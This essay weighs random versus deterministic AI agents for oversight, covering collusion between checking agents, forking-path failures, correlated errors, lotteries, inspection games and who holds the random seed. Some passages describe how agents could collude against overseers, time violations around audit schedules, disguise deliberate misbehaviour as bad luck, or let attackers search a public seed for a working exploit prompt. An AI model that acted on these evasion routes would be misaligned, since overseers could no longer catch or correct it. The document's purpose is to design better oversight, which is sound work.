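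In Glass's tournament, the judge always carries out the strategy a player has published, which leaves out the hardest part of commitment. Outside the tournament, an agent's owner could publish one strategy and run another. Other players would need proof that the published text controls the agent, or would have to infer its strategy from its behaviour. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) takes the second approach by having a language model write many short programs that could explain what an agent has done so far. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies, so it needs no formal proofs.

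Greater openness between agents can be bad for the people overseeing them. Some safety methods have one agent check another, and the two may prefer to cover for each other. Duclaux and colleagues model such collusion as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. In their simulations with eight small programs, populations generally became more cooperative as the programs learned more about each other, and with full openness every population ended in complete cooperation. None of these programs was a language model, but if language model agents behave similarly, an overseer who relies on one to report another's misconduct should limit what the agents can learn about each other.

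## Would a deterministic agent be easier to oversee?

If random draws make an agent harder to trust, an overseer might prefer an agent without them. The argument for a deterministic agent has four premises:

1. A deterministic agent repeats itself.
2. An overseer can predict whatever repeats.
3. The one output an overseer sees represents the model.
4. Removing the randomness loses nothing of value.

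### Testing the premises

Determinism guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input, and an agent rarely gets the same input twice. A deterministic rule can still treat nearly identical cases differently. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) discusses an earlier method for turning a randomised classifier, which approves each person with some probability, into a deterministic one with the same overall results. Under that method, similar people typically received very different predictions. Suppose a bank scrambles each applicant's reference number and approves the applicants whose scrambled numbers fall in the lowest 60%. The same applicant will get the same answer every time, but nobody could predict that answer from the applicant's finances.

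Overseers can also mistake a few matching runs for determinism. *Replayable Financial Agents* gives the example of an agent that chooses one label 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs would all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs 43%. One part of an agent's behaviour can also repeat while another varies. In the paper's task on faulty data records, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. It quarantined a record with a negative trade price in all three runs, but called the tool for alerting a human in only one.

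An overseer may have to run a deterministic agent in full to predict its next action. This requires a copy of the agent and everything it will read, including tool results that may not exist yet. With the same information and the random seed, an overseer could predict a sampling agent just as well. Determinism therefore lets an overseer predict the agent without a seed, but the prediction takes just as much computation.

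A single output also doesn't show how close an agent came to acting differently. Suppose that at a decisive point an agent gives a 51% chance to asking for permission and 49% to deleting a file. Greedy decoding produces the same safe text as it would if the chances were 99.9% and 0.1%. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such points by resampling from individual tokens. Across seven tasks, they found many tokens, including some punctuation marks, at which a different draw led to a very different outcome. Analysing one chain of reasoning this way often takes millions of tokens, according to *Forking Fast* (2026), a follow-up that tries to reduce the computation required.

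If a greedy agent gives a harmful action a probability of 49% and a safe one 51%, it will choose the safe action whenever exactly the same situation recurs, but a slightly different prompt could make the harmful action more probable. Evaluators can find such situations by sampling, even if the agent will run greedily in use. However, the frequencies they measure will not be its real failure rates.

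Removing randomness has drawbacks besides slower servers. *Stochastic CHAOS*, which argues against making determinism the default, points out that models often do better on maths problems when they sample several chains of reasoning and vote on the answer. Greedy decoding produces only one chain. It also warns that once somebody finds an exploit, determinism makes it reliable.

Randomness protects less against exploits when an attacker can retry many times. If a prompt works 1% of the time, an attacker has about a 3% chance of succeeding within three tries and about a 99% chance within 500. Deterministic failures are also easier to fix, because developers can reproduce them. *Stochastic CHAOS* itself calls exact repeatability extremely valuable for debugging, but for ordinary use it recommends keeping the distribution of outputs stable across seeds and hardware.

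### Ten thousand copies in one situation

Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent face the same situation at once. If they are deterministic, they all make the same choice, and the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that this choice is wrong. If they sample, each copy independently has a 1% chance of choosing wrongly. The standard deviation for the sampling agents is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10:

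| | Same fixed choice | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 995 | 10 |
| Chance of no failures | 99% | Almost zero |
| Chance of more than 200 failures | 1% | Almost zero |

If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the two groups cause the same harm on average. The fixed choice is worse when harm grows faster than the number of failures. A bank could correct 100 mistaken payments in a day, but 10,000 might force it to close. Independent draws are worse when a single failure causes most of the harm. If every copy knows the same password, one leak exposes it, and independent draws make at least one leak almost certain.

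A company that runs one deterministic copy first will discover a shared mistake before the other 9,999 copies act, whereas a single sampling copy would reveal it only 1% of the time. Deterministic copies lose this advantage if they all act at once, or if the trial copy faces a slightly different situation from the rest.

When many copies of a system share a fault, a single fix can also correct all of them. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis to fix their software after at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones* (2026).

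Sampling often helps less than the table suggests, because the copies sample separately but from the same probabilities. If the model misunderstands a situation and gives the wrong action a 95% chance, about 9,500 of the 10,000 copies will fail. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that programmers who rely on the same models may put similar vulnerabilities into the software of several large companies. It also found that changing the temperature did not fix the lack of variety in models' output.

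Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors also weaken oversight of one model by another, since a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will mark the wrong answer correct.

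The 33% baseline assumes that models that answer incorrectly are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. If one wrong option is especially misleading, unrelated models may often choose it too. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

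### Deliberate lotteries

Decisions about people raise the same problem. Suppose 20 employers each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If they all use one deterministic model and the same job description, 75% of applicants get no interviews. If each employer instead picked a quarter of the applicants at random, 0.3% (0.75^20) would get none. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, where each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants still got no interviews.

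However, Kim and colleagues also found that some applicants benefited when every employer used the same model. In a simulated job market where each employer had one vacancy, the applicants who were hired tended to get jobs they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of employers' hires even if it judges individual candidates more accurately than the methods it replaces.

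In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose lotteries for some of these decisions. They argue that if one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has 49%, always choosing the first is unfair to the second, whose claim is almost as strong. But a lottery could give the kidney to a patient with a 1% chance over one with 99%. Their compromise gives some places directly to the strongest candidates and holds a weighted lottery among those near the cut-off. In one simulation, this reduced the decision-makers' expected benefit by 2%. When there were at least three decision-makers, it also cut the share of people rejected by all of them by more than 20%.

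Jain and colleagues oppose lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant deserves a judgment on the facts. They also reject the natural inconsistency of human judges as a substitute for a lottery, because the odds it produces do not follow the strength of people's claims. The same objection applies to token sampling. A model's probability of writing "reject" does not measure how much an applicant deserves the job, so an operator who wants a fair lottery should set the odds explicitly and use ordinary software to make the draw.

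Randomness can also make a decision system harder to game. If applicants know the exact score needed for a loan, some will manipulate their details to reach it. According to *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), choosing at random among several classifiers discourages this, even if the owner publishes all the classifiers and the probability of choosing each one.

Two problems can undo the benefit. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) describes a bank that flips a coin for applicants with middling scores. If the bank allows reruns, applicants can keep asking for them until they are approved. The bank could prevent this by fixing one seed per application, so that a repeat gives the same result. The other problem is that it can be hard to commit to randomising. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) proves that in many natural cases where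 a randomised classifier is more accurate than the best deterministic one, its owner would be tempted to abandon it. Alice faces a similar temptation in the trust game, where she cannot bind herself to reject an agent that is still worth trusting.

### Responsibility and bad luck

Critics of randomness can argue that it makes responsibility harder to assign. When ordinary software makes a bad payment, investigators can often find the faulty rule and the person who approved it. But the operator of a sampling agent can say that nobody chose the payment, since the model gave it only a 0.1% chance and the random draw selected it.

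An agent's operator chooses the model, the temperature, the agent's permissions and the number of runs. A company that runs an agent a million times with a 0.1% failure rate should expect about 1,000 failures, much as a manufacturer expects some defective products. It can be responsible for accepting that rate even if it could not know which runs would fail. This argument is weaker when the company had no reasonable way to discover the rate.

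Randomness also makes incidents harder to reproduce, but investigators can establish what happened from a complete log. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, recommends keeping records that let investigators reconstruct a single decision and trace a fault to every decision it affected. In its proposed process, deterministic software produces the evidence, a language model may draft findings from it, and a person checks the cited records before signing off. Investigators treat the trading agent's own explanation as a claim to test. This process does not require the agent itself to be deterministic.

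A more serious worry is that an operator could pass off a bad act as bad luck. An auditor usually needs a series of incidents to tell which it was. Suppose an operator says its agent makes unauthorised trades in one run out of 1,000, and an auditor finds five in 1,000 runs. If the operator is right, the chance of finding at least five is about 0.4%. The auditor should still consider how many operators there are, because among 1,000 honest ones, about four would have a record this bad by chance.

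An agent that deliberately misbehaves at a low rate is hard to detect from records, since its failures may look like accidents. Determinism does not remove this difficulty. A deterministic agent might still misbehave, but only when some rare detail appears in its input, and its operator could then blame the failure on an unusual situation instead of unlucky sampling.

### Surprise inspections

An overseer can make its checks random whether or not the agent's behavior is random. Game theorists study such checks through inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to catch someone who has a reason to break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces this work from its start in arms control in the 1960s to later uses in auditing and environmental monitoring.

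*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that, in the simplest version, both sides act randomly in the only equilibrium. If the inspector always checked, the other side would obey, and the inspector could save money by staying away. If the inspector never checked, the other side would always break the rules.

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses inspections over several periods. Suppose an overseer can audit an agent on only one of two days. The agent gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 1 if caught, and knows after the first day whether the audit has happened. With a fixed schedule, it can violate on the other day and gain 1 for certain. If the overseer instead audits on the first day with probability p, and otherwise on the second, the agent's average gains are:

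violate on the first day: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

wait, then violate only if the audit is over: p

These are equal when p is one third, which reduces the agent's average gain to one third whichever it chooses.

Von Stengel also shows that if the inspector must follow a random schedule of this kind, the other side obeys as long as any inspections remain. The agent in the example would then violate only on the second day, and only if the audit had already taken place, which happens a third of the time. An overseer could prevent this by deciding at random each day whether to audit, regardless of past audits, so that the audits never run out. To deter the agent, the overseer would have to audit on just over half the days, or just over a tenth if the penalty were nine times the gain.

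A field experiment on drunk driving supports the idea. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) studied police checkpoints in Rajasthan, India. Some police stations kept their checkpoints in the best location, and others rotated them among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by a quarter, but fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The researchers found clear evidence that drivers learned where the checkpoints were and changed their behaviour.

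An AI agent may not respond like these drivers. Deterrence requires an agent that expects to be caught and cares about the penalty, which may not be true of one that starts every run without memories. Random checks would still give the overseer a fair sample of the agent's runs. The overseer should use ordinary software to choose which runs to check, since language models tend to choose predictably.

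### Who should hold the seed?

An agent can be unpredictable to an attacker but reproducible for an auditor, depending on who holds the seed. The following comparison of four arrangements is reasoning from how seeds work, not the result of an experiment. It assumes that the operator has removed numerical nondeterminism and that anyone who replays or predicts a run also has the model, its settings and the exact input:

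| Arrangement | Who can predict the draw | Replay | Exploitation by adversaries | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No seed kept | Nobody | From the log only | They can learn the odds and retry | Others can check only the odds |
| Operator only | The operator | The operator can rerun the draw | As above, unless the seed leaks | Others have to trust the operator |
| Escrow for auditors | The escrow holder, and the operator if it keeps a copy | Auditors can rerun the draw | As above, unless the seed leaks | Auditors can vouch for the action |
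| Public before the run | Everyone | Anyone can rerun the draw | They can search for a winning input in private | Others can check the action themselves |

Discarding the random seed prevents anyone from stealing it, but also makes the draw impossible to check. A post on an LSE blog makes this point about computerised lotteries. Even if the organisers publish all their code, a reviewer cannot confirm the winner without a record of the randomness. Without the seed, an agent's log would still show what happened, but not whether the operator ran the agent several times and kept the result it liked.

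If only the operator holds the seed, it can investigate its own incidents, but it can also cheat by trying seeds until one gives the result it wants. It can then reveal that seed and show that the result followed from it. A matching replay is therefore good evidence only if the operator fixed the seed before it knew the request.

Escrow can provide this evidence. *Accountable Algorithms*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), uses the example of an airport that searches 5% of passengers at random. Passengers should not be able to predict a search, but should be able to check afterwards that the selection was genuine. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a version by the computer scientist Ed Felten. Each morning, officials choose a secret random value and publish the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope containing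 it. At the end of the day, they open the envelope so that the public can check the selections.

An agent's operator could seal a seed in the same way before each run. If the operator might already know the request, it should also mix in a number that nobody could have known when it sealed the seed. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, the seed for a public draw must be verifiable, unpredictable in advance, and outside the control of anyone who might cheat. Lottery results and the last digits of stock prices are possible sources.

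Escrow could also help agents trust each other. In the trust game, an escrow holder could run Bob's agent with the sealed seed and tell Alice only whether it will cooperate, so she would not see the seed, the prompt or any password the agent might draw. This would work only if Alice trusted the escrow holder and Bob could not change the agent or its input after the test.

Publishing the seed before the run would let Alice make this check herself, but it would also help attackers. Suppose an agent approves a certain kind of false refund claim 10% of the time. An attacker with the seed and a copy of the agent can test different wordings in private, find one that works after about ten tries, and send only that one. If the seed is secret, the attacker has to send each attempt to the real agent, where the operator may notice the failures. Outsiders could not run these private tests on a closed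 model, because they do not have its weights.

A deterministic agent that uses greedy decoding is as exposed to attackers as one with a public seed, because neither has a secret draw that an attacker must guess. An operator who wants anyone to be able to check the draw can instead seal a new seed for each run and publish it afterwards, when it is too late for an attacker to use it to choose an input.
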